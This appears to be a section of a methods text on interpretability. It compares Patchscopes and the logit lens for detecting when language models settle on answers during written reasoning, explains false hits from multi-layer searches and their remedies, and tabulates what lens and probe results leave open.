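Patchscopes inserts an activation into another prompt and lets the model continue from there. The decoder therefore includes the model's remaining layers, which can do further computation.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Patchscopes with the logit lens on 8,864 steps of written reasoning from three models in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They looked for the final answer, not an intermediate value, to find out when each model had settled on it. At middle layers, the decoders agreed on 75.6% of steps, and only Patchscopes found the answer in the other 24.4%. At the final layer, they agreed on 74.7% of steps, and only the logit lens found the answer in 1.5%.

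Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is conservative and that Patchscopes confirms its positive results. But the same pattern would appear if Patchscopes often computed the answer itself. A decoder that ignored the activation and always gave the correct answer would agree with the lens every time the lens found the answer. For example, if the lens found the answer in 10% of steps at middle layers, Patchscopes would have found it in 34.4%, and the agreement rate would not show whether the answers that only Patchscopes found had been in the activations.

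Some of them could be real misses by the lens. At the end of a reasoning step, the model usually has to predict the start of the next sentence, so an answer needed later may rank low. Drifting coordinates are a less likely cause. If drift had been hiding answers, a tuned lens should have found more of them than the logit lens did, but the two agreed at least 99.2% of the time in all four comparisons. However, Li and colleagues trained the tuned lens on only 30 problems, which may not have been enough to correct the drift.

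There is also evidence that an inserted activation can lead the model to compute an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* took activations from written reasoning and inserted them into a prompt that asked for only the answer. On average, 17% of these activations led to the correct answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. The prompt contained the full question, so the model could have used the activation as a hint and solved the rest itself.

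A related experiment in the same study makes this explanation more plausible. The researchers rotated the prompt's last activation toward a direction built from the activations that had worked and away from those that had failed. This raised Llama's mean accuracy from 46% to 85%. On questions that required computation, the model wrote short intermediate steps before answering. In one arithmetic problem, it wrote four lines before giving the answer, 48. The changed activation probably led the model to work through the problem and did not itself supply the answer.

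Whether the 24.4% were misses by the lens or computation by Patchscopes is therefore still an open question, and both may have contributed. Several tests could help to separate them:

- Insert the activation into a prompt that doesn't contain the question. The decoder then has to get everything it needs from the activation.
- Insert it at a later layer, which leaves fewer layers for further computation. If the hits disappear, computation becomes a more likely explanation, although the activation may also be harder to use in an unfamiliar layer.
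- Use an activation from before the model has read all the inputs. In (3 + 4) × 5, the activation at the token 4 can't hold 35. If Patchscopes gets 35 from it in a prompt that supplies the 5, the decoder has done the multiplication.

### Searching many layers and positions

A decoder applied at many layers and positions has many chances to find a value that isn't there. Suppose a researcher tests two positions in a 30-layer model, and each of these 60 cells has an independent 1% chance of a false hit. The chance of at least one false hit is

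1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

With 60 layers and ten filler positions, there are 600 cells and the chance is 99.8%. If similarity between neighboring layers made the 60 cells behave like ten independent ones, the chance would be about 10%.

Choosing the best cell also inflates accuracy. Suppose no cell holds any information about a two-way label, and a researcher tests a probe at each of 60 cells on 100 prompts. Each score will be around 50%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the scores are independent, the highest will average about 62%.

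One remedy is to choose the cell on one set of prompts and score it on another, where the 62% would fall to about 50%. In their word-swapping experiments, Zahedi and colleagues chose the best layer using a random half of the pairs, measured success on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. The success rates changed by at most five percentage points, so selecting the best layer had not produced the main result.

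Another remedy is to run the same search for wrong values. In a separate experiment, Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it to reason step by step and checked whether a lens ranked the final answer first at any layer of any token before the reasoning began. They repeated the search for plausible wrong answers. If a question had several, they counted the one the lens ranked highest, which made the comparison stricter.

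On single-fact questions, the Jacobian lens found the correct answer in 92% of cases, while the lenses found a wrong answer in at most 5%. On object-ordering puzzles, the Jacobian lens found the correct answer in 5% of cases, but wrong answers appeared in 16–20%. Finding the correct answer to an ordering puzzle was therefore no evidence that the model had solved it in advance.

Researchers can also avoid choosing a cell. Brauer and colleagues added up each token's scores across all the filler positions and the upper half of the layers, then ranked the tokens by total. An isolated false hit adds little to the total. A token that the lens scores highly everywhere would still rank high, so they first subtracted each token's average probability across prompts.

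### What different patterns of results leave open

The table below lists the main patterns of results from running a lens, a linear probe and a nonlinear probe at the same layers and positions.

| Result | Possible explanations | What to test next |
|---|---|---|
| The lens finds the value | The model computed it; the lens derived it from associated information; the search produced a false hit | Run the same search on wrong values, then swap the value and check whether the answer changes as predicted |
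| Only the linear probe finds it | The model stores it in directions that the lens misses, or it has no single token; the probe combines separate inputs or has memorized labels | Probe for each input and for a matched function, using inputs left out of training; then swap the value |
| Only the nonlinear probe finds it | The model stores it nonlinearly; the probe computes it; a different labeling would make it linear | Try other labels, and run the same probe on a matched function and an untrained network; then block the step that would combine the inputs |
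| No decoder finds it | The model doesn't compute it; the value is at another position or in a form that the decoders can't read; the probes' training failed | Check the decoders on a value known to be present, test other positions, and look for the intermediate values of other solutions |

Other patterns usually indicate a problem with the probes. Apart from the normalization step, a lens ranks tokens by linear functions of the activation, so if the lens reliably ranks a value first and a linear probe misses it, the probe was probably poorly trained. A nonlinear probe that does worse than a linear one has probably overfitted.
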